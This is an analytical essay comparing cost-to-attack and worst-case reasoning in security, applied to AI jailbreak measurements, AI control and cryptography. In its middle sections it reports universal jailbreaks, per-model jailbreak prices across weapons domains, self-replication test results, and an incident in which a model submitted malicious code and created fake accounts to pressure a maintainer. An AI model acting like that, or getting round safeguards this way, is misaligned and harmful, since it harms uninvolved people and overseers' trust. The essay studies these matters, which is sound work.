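# Cost-to-attack and worst-case reasoning in arguments about controlling AI systems

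## Two ways to judge a defence

People who build defences, or decide whether to trust them, commonly judge them in one of two ways. They can estimate the cost to attack, which is the minimum money, time or skill an attacker needs to defeat the defence. The defence is good enough if the attackers they worry about cannot or will not commit that much. Or they can use worst-case reasoning, and judge the system by the most damaging thing any attacker of a given kind could do to it, however unlikely. They then ask whether the system has any weakness at all, because they assume the attacker will find it. Both methods have long been used in computer security and now appear in arguments about AI.

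Both ways of judging a defence give the same result for an unlocked door, but they can give different results for one that is hard, though possible, to get through. Test results that the British government published in December 2025 show how this can happen.

The results came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested the most capable AI models since November 2023. It also tests safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving users harmful help. A company may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second system that watches the conversation and blocks dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way round these measures, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests rather than just one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and that the resulting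 answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

They also reported how long it took. In one test, on requests for help with biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. In another, on a system released six months later, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak and needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

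Under worst-case reasoning, every system the Institute tested fails if the attackers are experts with a working day to spare, because such an attacker can find a vulnerability in each one. The system that held for seven hours fails just as the one that held for ten minutes does, so the 40-fold increase in time does not change the verdict.

Someone who reasons from cost to attack would say the defence got much better, because an attack that used to take minutes now takes a specialist a day and some original research. Many people who could have managed the earlier attack could not manage this one, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own expert did. Whether the defence is now good enough depends on who is attacking and how much they value the answers.

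The UK government's press release on the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, contains both verdicts a paragraph apart: every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", and there had been a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The two statements are consistent, but a minister deciding whether to worry would get opposite advice from them.

The evidence for universal jailbreaks is stronger than the evidence for the 40-fold figure. Producing one universal jailbreak is enough to show that a system has one, and the AI Security Institute's testers did so each time. The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of tests in one of the most heavily defended categories of request. The Institute often found safeguards in other categories much easier to get round. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, took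 about as little time to break as those less defended categories. The Institute also warned that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it. The figure therefore shows only that, on one kind of request, one well-defended model took about 40 times as much expert time to break as a model from half a year earlier, not that safeguards in general became 40 times better.

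Within those limits, the rise seems to be real and to come from companies' spending on defences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the Institute attributed it to targeted investment, not to the models' growing ability. The Institute's data from a public attack competition support this, since differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

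According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute's team later got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. By July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI was reporting such results in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives costs ranging from under $300 for two models to an estimated $14,000 or more for two others.

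The AI Security Institute argues that the cost of an attack matters even if the attack is going to succeed. Any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to build over time, so safeguards on today's leading models cannot permanently keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands. They can delay the date at which it becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. Some people call this interval an adaptation buffer. The argument is good where the harm comes from many people getting access, but weaker where one determined expert is enough to cause it.

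The people in this dispute can agree on the facts, but they still need to settle when each way of reasoning gives the right answer.

Whether a defence passes depends heavily on how one describes the attacker. An adversary is an agent, human or machine, that searches for ways to make a system fail. A threat model is a statement of what one is protecting, from whom, and what one assumes those attackers know and can do. The set of attackers that a security claim covers is its adversary class, which may be limited by money, skill, access or computation. The worst-case verdict above assumed an adversary class of "experts with a working day to spare". If the class were novices with a free evening, the later system might pass, at least until an expert published a working jailbreak. (The ten-minute attack was so quick partly because someone else had already discovered it.) Anyone reasoning about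 the worst case therefore still has to answer questions about cost-to-attack, and answers some of them at the start by choosing which attackers count.

### Security is different from safety

This is necessary because attacks are not like accidents. *A Brief Introduction to Information Security* (Böhme and Moore, 2013) defines security as protection against intentional malice and safety as protection against accidental threats, such as technical or human failure. An engineer who worries about accidents can use probability theory. She measures how a material behaves under stress or looks up how often a part has failed, and the average failure rate is often all she needs.

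The average failure rate is a poor guide when someone is trying to cause the failure, because that person chooses where and when it happens. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in a thousand, at random. That rate is the right one for users who make a harmful request by accident. But an attacker can send a thousand variations of the same request. If each has an independent 0.001 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who finds a wording that works can then reuse it and share it, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100% until the developer fixes the hole.

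Böhme and Moore conclude that game theory, the mathematics of agents who anticipate one another, suits security better than probability theory does, and that security engineers have traditionally taken the simpler route of preparing for the worst case. These engineers imagine an adversary with extraordinary powers, who can, for example, read every message on a network and alter any of them unnoticed. They deem a system insecure if they find a way for this adversary to win, and secure otherwise.

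A working attack proves that a defence can be broken, but a failed search shows only that the people who looked did not find an attack. That is strong evidence that the defence is secure if they were skilled and searched for years, but weak evidence if they searched for only an afternoon.

Computer security uses cost-to-attack reasoning as well as worst-case reasoning. In the same chapter as the all-powerful eavesdropper, Böhme and Moore describe an adversary who is rational and short of resources, and who therefore attacks the weakest part of a system. They also point out that security based on the difficulty of a computation needs an expiry date. In their example, guessing every possible key to an encrypted message would take four years on today's computers. If processors double in speed every 18 months, the same job will take three months for someone who starts six years from now.

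The vocabulary is less settled in writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safety" to mean that an AI system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and "security" to mean that it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks. Under those definitions, a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice is a safety problem. The choice of method should depend on whether anyone is trying to make the system fail, which is Böhme and Moore's distinction.

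Some AI failures have no adversary. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They call such cases mistakes, and think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual roll-outs, should work about as well on them as on human mistakes.

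### The user and the model

When there is an adversary, it may be a person or the AI itself. Shah and colleagues separate the two cases by who has the bad intent. In misuse, a person deliberately gets the AI to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. It might, for instance, give confident answers that pass its overseers' checks even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong.

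Arguments about AI often conflate these, typically by moving from "people can jailbreak every model" to "nobody can control these models". But a jailbreak gets a model to do what a user wants over the developer's objection, and a misaligned AI can act against the developer's wishes without one. A model could therefore be misaligned even if no user could jailbreak it, or well-meaning but easy to trick. The 40-fold figure is evidence about human attackers but provides very little about the model as attacker.

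The AI Security Institute keeps the two apart and measures them differently. For human attackers it counts hours of expert effort. For the danger from models themselves it tracks abilities that a model would need in order to escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers. On 11 simplified tasks of that kind, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. There is no price in these results, and it is not obvious what the price would be. Raising the cost of an attack works on a crowd of people, some of whom give up. A model already running on its developer's computers pays no wages and needs no break-in, so one mostly wants to know whether it can do the thing at all. (It may still run a risk that someone catches it, which is a cost of a sort.)

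At the end of 2025, the danger from models themselves still lay mostly in their abilities. The UK government could report that no model in the AI Security Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed in July 2026, during one of the Institute's cybersecurity tests. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The targets were real people with no part in the test, though no harm resulted. No user had asked for the attack, because the testers had prompted the model only to complete an evaluation.

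The AI Security Institute urged caution about this result, and noted that the models in the configurations it tested were not commercially available. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. That sounds like a mistake rather than malice. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a separate set of simulations in which that OpenAI model carried out more such attacks than two of its predecessors did. Mythos 5 seems to have been pursuing the task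 its testers gave it, by means they would have forbidden, rather than hostile aims of its own. But it still looked for a way into somebody's system, which is enough reason to include it in a threat model.

How researchers classify loss of control affects how developers can test for it. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and reserve malicious use for people. Shah and colleagues classify much the same danger under adversaries. If a misaligned AI is a kind of malfunction, developers can hope to measure how often it fails in testing and expect a similar rate in real use. If it is an adversary, the objection to average failure rates applies in full, because the model might behave well precisely when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. This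 undermines the assumption that failure rates in testing will carry over to real use, though it does not prove that any model behaves well for strategic reasons.

Work against one of these attackers can even help the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making an AI pursue its developers' aims will serve anyone who takes the developers' place. Someone who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can use the same techniques to make it pursue their own aims.

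The kind of attacker also doesn't determine which method to use. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues have testers attack the safeguards and see how far they get, which measures effort. Since a real attacker may try much harder, they give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, which moves the test towards the worst case. They say such tests can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research. Against misalignment, they plan for the possibility that training has failed, and treat the model as an untrusted insider whose access they restrict and whose actions they monitor. This approach is called AI control, and it aims to keep an AI from causing catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned and trying to cause one.

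The attackers can also join forces. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its weights. An estimate of what it would cost that person to break in from outside would be of little use, because the model could give them access from inside.

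## Cost to attack: how it is defined and measured

The idea of estimating the cost of an attack came to computer security from physical security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called it the "work factor" principle, which compares the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of likely attackers.

A work factor depends on the method of attack as well as the defence. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. If an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, trying them all takes about 53 days of nonstop typing, and they thought such a password might be adequate. With a computer that tries a million passwords a second, it takes less than half a second.

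Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the work factor principle fits computers only imperfectly. One can calculate the work factor of a password because guessing is a search through a list of known length, but many other protections can't be defeated by such a search. If a program correctly checks every request to open a file against a table of permissions, trying requests systematically will not get past it. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the program, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take.

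The safeguards on AI models have the same problem. Nobody has a list of all the ways to phrase a harmful request, or knows what share of them would work, so people can't calculate the cost of a jailbreak in advance and have to find it by attempting jailbreaks.

### The least an attacker must spend

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, wanted to measure ordinary software this way. He defined its "cost to break" as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". Cost to attack is the same idea for any kind of defence:

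cost to attack = the minimum of cost(a), over every attack a that succeeds

Cost to attack is a minimum, so only the cheapest way in counts. Suppose a burglar could get into a house by drilling the front door, for $2,000, or by breaking a window, for $50. The cost to attack is $50, and a better door wouldn't change that. Schechter's phrase "for anyone" means that the figure is what the most efficient attacker would spend, and a novice may have to spend far more. His definition also includes the cost of finding a weakness, so the figure can fall sharply when somebody publishes one, as with the AI Security Institute's ten-minute attack.

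Some attacks are also reusable. Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 may be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but he adds in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can reuse across many requests.

### Budget and deterrence

An estimate of the cost to attack is only useful next to some fact about the attacker. One such fact is how much the attacker can spend. Under the budget test, a defence passes if the attack costs more than the attacker has, whether in money, time, skilled staff or computing power. How badly the attacker wants to succeed makes no difference. (Some security standards grade attackers on roughly this basis.)

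The deterrence test is for attackers who could afford the attack but may not think it worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain if it does, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. An attacker who goes by the average return will stay away if

pG − C − qL < 0

G and L need not be sums of money. G is whatever the attacker would give up to succeed, and L might be a prison sentence, though it is less clear what would count as a loss to an AI.

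Suppose a thief would gain $50,000, has a 20% chance of success and runs no risk of punishment. An attempt is worth 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 to him on average. If it costs $8,000, he expects to make $2,000 and goes ahead. If the defender raises the cost to $12,000, he expects to lose $2,000 and gives up. For an attacker who values success at $5 million, an attempt with the same chance of success is worth $1 million on average, so the extra $4,000 hardly matters. To deter this attacker by cost alone, the defender would have to make each attempt cost more than $1 million. If attempts still cost $12,000, the defender could instead cut the chance of success to below 0.24%.

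The risk of punishment can deter an attacker in the same way as a higher cost. If a thief expects a $2,000 profit from an attempt that costs him $8,000, a 5% chance of losing another $50,000 lowers his expected return by $2,500 and turns the profit into a $500 loss. The same risk makes no practical difference to an attacker with $5 million at stake.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same attack. Someone who values success at $5 million but has only $10,000 can't pay for a $12,000 attempt, although the price wouldn't deter him. A spy agency with a billion-dollar budget could easily pay for it, but has no reason to if it values success at $50,000 and has a 20% chance of succeeding. It's therefore risky to call a defence "too expensive to break" without saying which test it passes. The first attacker becomes dangerous if he finds a rich backer, and the second if the prize becomes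 more valuable.

The budget test is less clear-cut when attempts can fail. An attacker with $8,000 can make one $8,000 attempt, with a 20% chance of success. With $40,000 he can make five, and if they are independent, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The defender therefore has to decide what chance of a break-in is tolerable before asking whether an attacker can afford to get in. The average spending per success is C/p, which is $40,000 when attempts cost $8,000 and $60,000 when they cost $12,000. If there is no penalty, the deterrence test compares this average with G. The price rise stops the thief because his G of $50,000 lies between the two averages.

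Deterrence also depends on the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong. If the thief believes his chance of success is 50% when it is 20%, he'll pay $12,000 for an attempt he thinks is worth $25,000. He loses money on average, but the defender still faces a 20% chance of a break-in.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, applies a simpler condition to criminals who want money, E{G} − C > 0, meaning that the average gain, counting failed attempts, must exceed the cost. If the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, this condition rules out no attacks, and the defender is back to what Herley calls the traditional threat model, in which she must block every possible attack. On this view, worst-case reasoning about whether a weakness exists is a limiting case of cost reasoning.

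Herley thinks cybercrime never reaches that limit. No theft brings in an infinite sum, and if any attack cost nothing, criminals would use it on everybody all the time. Spam, for instance, would overwhelm all other traffic. This argument is convincing for theft, but less so for someone who wants to kill a great many people, since nobody knows what such a person would pay.

### Finding the cost by offering rewards

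Schechter's way of measuring the cost to attack is to offer people money for a break and see at what price they deliver one.

Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's program and somebody sells it one. The cost to attack that program is then at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price. To show that its own program is strong, the firm offers $5,000 for every new weakness and fixes each one reported until the reports stop. Schechter argues that the cost to attack the firm's program is then at least $5,000, since anyone who expected to find a weakness for less would have done so and kept the difference. If the upper limit for the rival's program is below the lower limit for its own, the firm can tell customers that its program is more secure, at least until the rival fixes the weakness.

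A firm that sets a fixed reward too high overpays for many weaknesses, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose the best tester could find a weakness for $6,000 and the next best for $9,000. The best tester would like to wait for a bigger reward, but if she waits until it passes $9,000, her competitor may claim it first. The firm should therefore pay between $6,000 and $9,000, and the price it pays should stay close to the real cost of finding a weakness.

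The upper bound from this method is much more reliable than the lower bound, because anyone can check a working attack. The lower bound depends on the absence of reports, so the firm has to assume that everyone capable of finding a weakness had heard of the offer, trusted the firm to pay, and had no better use for what they found. Schechter considers a criminal who offers less than the reward and so loses the bidding, but a criminal who offers more would win without the firm ever knowing. The firm also wouldn't hear from a government agency that found a weakness and kept it for its own use. The method therefore works best for weaknesses worth less to an attacker than the firm is willing to pay, and it is most likely to miss the attackers with the most to gain.

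Schechter writes, "Omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do." This is a good reason to measure what real people can do, but the people who answer a public offer are only some of those who might attack.

Failed attacks in general have this limitation because cost to attack is a minimum over all methods. A success by any method sets an upper bound on it, while a failure suggests a lower bound only for the methods tried. If testers spend $10,000 trying to pick a lock and fail, they have some evidence that picking it costs more than $10,000, but no evidence about the cost of getting in through a window.

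### Why so many possible attacks never happen

Many attacks that would cost very little still never happen. Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* About two billion people used the Internet at the time, and most ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5% of users were estimated to have had an account hijacked in a given year. If users were only as safe as their weakest habits, we would expect criminals to have robbed far more of them.

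Florêncio and Herley argue that the usual picture, with one attacker studying one victim, can't be true of everybody, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Most attackers go after a crowd. They pick one method, pay to use it on everyone they can reach, and collect only from the people it works on. In slightly simplified form, the profit from attacking N people is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(N), with n = N

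Here pᵢ is the chance that the method works on person i, Gᵢ is the gain if it does, C(N) is the cost of reaching all N people, and s is the chance that something else, such as a bank's fraud checks, stops the theft. The more effort the crowd together puts into resisting a method, the smaller the sum in the brackets. If that sum falls far enough, the method loses money, and criminals drop it even though it would still work on many people.

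Their best example is an attack on people who use their dog's name as their banking password, which can lose money even though it looks easy. Suppose that 1% of people use such a password, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. Because the attack is so simple, other criminals will also try it and get into the same accounts. If each account holds $100 and 100 criminals share it, each makes $1 for every million people attacked, which is less than it costs to find out the names of a million people's dogs.

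So no one attempts the attack, and the woman whose password is "Rover" is safe because of the passwords everyone else chose. Florêncio and Herley conclude that, among many users, how common a bad habit is matters at least as much as how bad it is. Everyone can be careless and still avoid being attacked if they are careless in different ways.

An attacker would do better by going only for the Rovers, but they are hard to find. Herley considers a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to be profitable, in a population where one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. The criminal needs some visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else, and would have to attack many people to learn what that sign is. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper of Herley's, concludes that criminals who put effort into each victim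 need the valuable victims to be few, very valuable and easy to spot.

The main expense of an attack often comes after the attacker gets in. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to receive the money and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each accomplice can be used for only one or two thefts. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank details sell, by some accounts, for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A cost-to-attack figure that covers only entry omits the cost of getting the money out.

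None of this helps someone an attacker has singled out. For an attacker who wants one particular account, the best method is the one with the highest chance of success for its cost, which is by definition the victim's weakest point. Florêncio and Herley accept that such a victim "can indeed afford to neglect no defense". Their analysis is about strangers who want money and don't care whose it is. It also leaves out attackers who act from revenge, curiosity or a wish for fame, and those who value the target for more than the money in it.

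The evidence for this argument is that it fits a known pattern. The 1% figures in the dog example are suppositions, and nobody has seen the attackers' financial records. Banks could also account for much of the low rate of harm, since a high value of s would protect careful and careless customers alike, and Florêncio and Herley say that s appears to be high. They treat the risk of arrest as negligible for Internet criminals, so qL is close to zero and cost is nearly the only deterrent. Their argument also depends on individual attention being expensive, which AI may change. Still, their central point, that an attack can be cheap and effective against a given person yet lose money as a business, does not depend on particular numbers.

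### What it costs to jailbreak a model

Attacking the safeguards on a popular AI model is more like attacking a single valuable target than a crowd of users, because everyone who wants to misuse the model faces the same safeguards. An attacker doesn't have to search for the one user in 10,000 with a weak spot, and careful users don't protect careless ones. The cost to attack the model itself is therefore worth knowing, and FAR.AI tried to measure it in July 2026.

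Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each model, with requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. They then divided the amount spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gave $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 found) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 found). They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

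An average like this doesn't quite match what an attacker needs, which is one jailbreak. It also treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. So Timm and colleagues calculated a second price, for an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it unless it works on at least half, and tests the survivors on about a hundred requests, stopping at the first that proves reliable. The price is roughly

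price per attempt × candidates tried before one succeeds × attempts per candidate

with an adjustment for near-duplicates. The results by domain were as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
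| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The exact prices depend heavily on how they are calculated. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of $24. The second method gives $206, and an attacker who skips the quick eight-request check would pay $954. The ranking depends much less on the method. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other two well above them.

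The entries of "over $14,200" are lower bounds calculated from attacks that failed. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand attacks in the pool would work, because a higher share would make the chance of 1,000 failures in a row less than about 5% (0.997^1000 is about 0.05). An attacker who drew from the same pool at random would then need more than 330 candidates on average to find one that works. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives the minimum price. The figure is the same wherever the testers found no working attack, because it depends only on how many attacks they tried and the cost of each test. It doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether breaking either would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

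It is also a lower bound only for this pool of attacks. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They state that passing their tests doesn't guarantee security. This warning is worth taking seriously because the AI Security Institute, whose experts could develop new attacks, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

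The table shows that random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that were cheap to jailbreak in every other domain. In the technical results, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works in at least one domain, and biology was not one of those domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates this result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked across every domain. Such differences between domains within a single model seem to be common. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, found that the amount needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

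The prices for the two weaker models may be higher or lower than what a real attacker would pay. They cover only the fees for querying the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to build one or do the work by hand. Seven hours of an expert's time at, say, $100 an hour would come to $700, which is more than any of the non-biology prices in the table for those two models. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the figures indicate relative difficulty rather than an absolute price.

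Skill, however, reduces the number of tries an attacker needs. When experts chose how to assemble the attacks, 385 out of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 out of 500 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacks were assembled at random, the counts were 63 and 18 out of 1,000. An attacker who knew as much as the experts would need only a few tries against either model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the experts' 500 attacks. The automated judge missed about 24% of the successful answers in a check against human labels, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher.

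The reported prices are for getting a model to give a detailed and relevant answer. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct or how much they would help someone do harm. Getting such an answer is one of many steps in making a weapon, and the rest may cost much more.

Subject to those limits, a budget test rules out few attackers on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, since almost anyone who can use the toolkit can find a few hundred dollars. A small criminal group could afford even $14,200, though that figure is only a minimum. On deterrence, Timm and colleagues label anything above $5,000 "strong". That is reasonable for the thief in the earlier example, who valued an attempt at $10,000 and would not pay $14,200 just to find a jailbreak. The same price would not deter the attacker who valued an attempt at $1 million.

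The thief also doesn't have to pay $14,200 if another model is good enough. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker can try other models when one refuses. The cost to attack for a given kind of help is therefore the lowest price among all the models good enough to provide it. If Grok 4.5 was good enough to help with hacking, the cost for that kind of help was $206 in July 2026, and no improvement to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could have raised it.

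## Worst-case adversaries in cryptography

Cryptography is the study of how to protect messages that other people can intercept, and its researchers have long prepared for the worst case. They write a threat model, which limits what an attacker can do, and require the system to hold against every attacker who fits it. The limits are necessary because an attacker who could do anything could read the message over the sender's shoulder.

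### What the attacker knows

A cipher uses secret information, called a key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Threat models now standardly assume that attackers know as much about a system as its designers do, and Böhme and Moore trace this assumption to Kerckhoffs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system".

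Diffie and Hellman (1979) give a practical reason for this rule in *Privacy and Authentication*. They argue that security shouldn't depend on the secrecy of something that is hard to change once it leaks. They compare a cipher to a combination lock on a safe. Anyone can buy the same lock and take it apart, so the owner relies on the combination, which she can reset if she thinks someone has learned it. Diffie and Hellman accept that a secret design is harder to break, and say that many users of cryptography kept their designs secret for that reason. But those users would face long delays and high costs if the design got out, and customers can't judge a cipher they aren't allowed to see.

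Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows some plaintext as well. A company might send a press release in encrypted form and later publish the original, which gives an eavesdropper both versions. A still stronger attacker can choose messages and see how the system encrypts them. Diffie and Hellman think designers should test ciphers against these stronger attackers, partly because this makes a cipher's strength easier to assess. A cipher that resists them also resists attackers who know less, so the designer doesn't have to predict how much a real attacker will find out.

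### An attacker who controls the network

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, block, alter or forge any message. The attacker can also take part as an ordinary user. Their only limit is that they can't decrypt a message without the right key.

Such an attacker can sometimes read secret messages anyway. In public-key encryption, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which they need to decrypt those messages. Suppose Alice encrypts a message with Bob's public key and sends it with her name attached. To confirm that it arrived, Bob's computer decrypts the message, encrypts it again with the named sender's public key, and sends it back. Mallory intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob's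 computer then sends Mallory the message encrypted with Mallory's public key, so he can read it.

Mallory's attack doesn't involve breaking the cipher, so it would work even if breaking the cipher took a billion years. Someone who estimated the cost to attack from the cipher's strength would have considered the wrong attack, and their estimate would be far too high. Dolev and Yao consider everything an attacker could do with the messages, which is how one finds easy attacks like this.

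### Unlimited and limited computation

Dolev and Yao took the strength of the cipher for granted. To judge the cipher itself, one has to decide how much computing the attacker can do. Shannon, in a paper published in 1949, set no limit. A cipher has what he called perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message:

P(message | ciphertext) = P(message)

A cipher called the one-time pad achieves this. It numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and uses a key that is a list of random numbers as long as the message. The sender moves each letter forward by the matching number, starting again at A after Z. With the key 3, 5, the message GO becomes JT. An eavesdropper who tries every key will find that 3, 5 turns JT back into GO, but also that 22, 5 turns it into NO, and that each other pair of letters has a key that produces it. All the keys were equally likely,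 so JT is no evidence for GO over NO, however fast the eavesdropper's computer is.

Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an eavesdropper can try every key and rule some messages out. Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* (2013) gives the example of a streamed film, which would need a key as long as the film. The sender also can't reuse a key, because subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. During the Cold War, someone on the Soviet side reused keys, and Western codebreakers read about 3,000 top-secret messages as a result.

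Shorter keys fail quickly against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Shannon estimated how much ciphertext such an attacker needs before only one sensible reading is left:

letters needed = bits in the key / redundant bits per letter

About 3.2 bits of each letter of English are redundant, meaning they can be predicted from the rest of the text (a U after a Q, for instance). A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. An attacker with unlimited computing power therefore needs about 88/3.2 ≈ 28 letters of ciphertext to find the key. For a 56-bit key, the same formula gives about 18 letters.

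Modern ciphers use short keys repeatedly, so none of them has perfect secrecy. Cryptographers accept this by making two assumptions, that an attacker can do only so much computing in a given time, and that a tiny chance of success is tolerable. The resulting claim has roughly this form:

for every attack A that takes at most t steps, P(A succeeds) ≤ ε

Here t is the maximum number of computing steps in an attack, and ε is the tolerable chance that it succeeds. With a 128-bit key, an attacker who tries a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. But the security claim is worst-case because it covers every attack of at most t steps, including clever ones that nobody has thought of yet.

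Security is also very hard to prove. Diffie and Hellman wrote in 1979 that the available theory couldn't prove any cipher of this kind infeasible to break, so cryptographers had to rely on experts who tried to break the cipher under conditions that favoured the attacker. That is still broadly true. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a system would require solving some well-known mathematical problem, but not that the problem is hard.

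### Every adversary class has a limit

Each of these attackers is powerful in one respect and limited in another. Shannon's attacker has unlimited computing power but can't see the key or make the sender reuse it. Dolev and Yao's attacker controls the network but can't break a cipher. The attacker in modern definitions can use any method, but only for t steps. A worst-case claim covers every member of an adversary class, and the class always has some limit. "Secure against any attacker" therefore means little without a stated limit.

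Attackers can succeed by doing something outside the limits assumed for them. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover the secret key of RSA, a popular public-key cipher, by measuring how long a computer took to use the key. This didn't refute earlier claims about RSA, which covered only attackers who see messages, but it showed that this adversary class was too small for some real systems.

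When the limit is on resources, a worst-case claim is the same thing as the budget test. Böhme and Moore note that one can sum up an attacker's abilities, such as computing power and time, as an amount of money. Let c be the cost to attack and B the most that any attacker in the class can spend. Then "no attacker in this class can get in" is true exactly when

c > B

As the attacker's budget B grows, more defences fail. With an unlimited budget, the test is whether any attack, whatever its cost, can defeat the system. The one-time pad passes as a way of keeping messages secret, if people use it correctly, but a cipher with a short, reusable key fails because the attacker can try every key.

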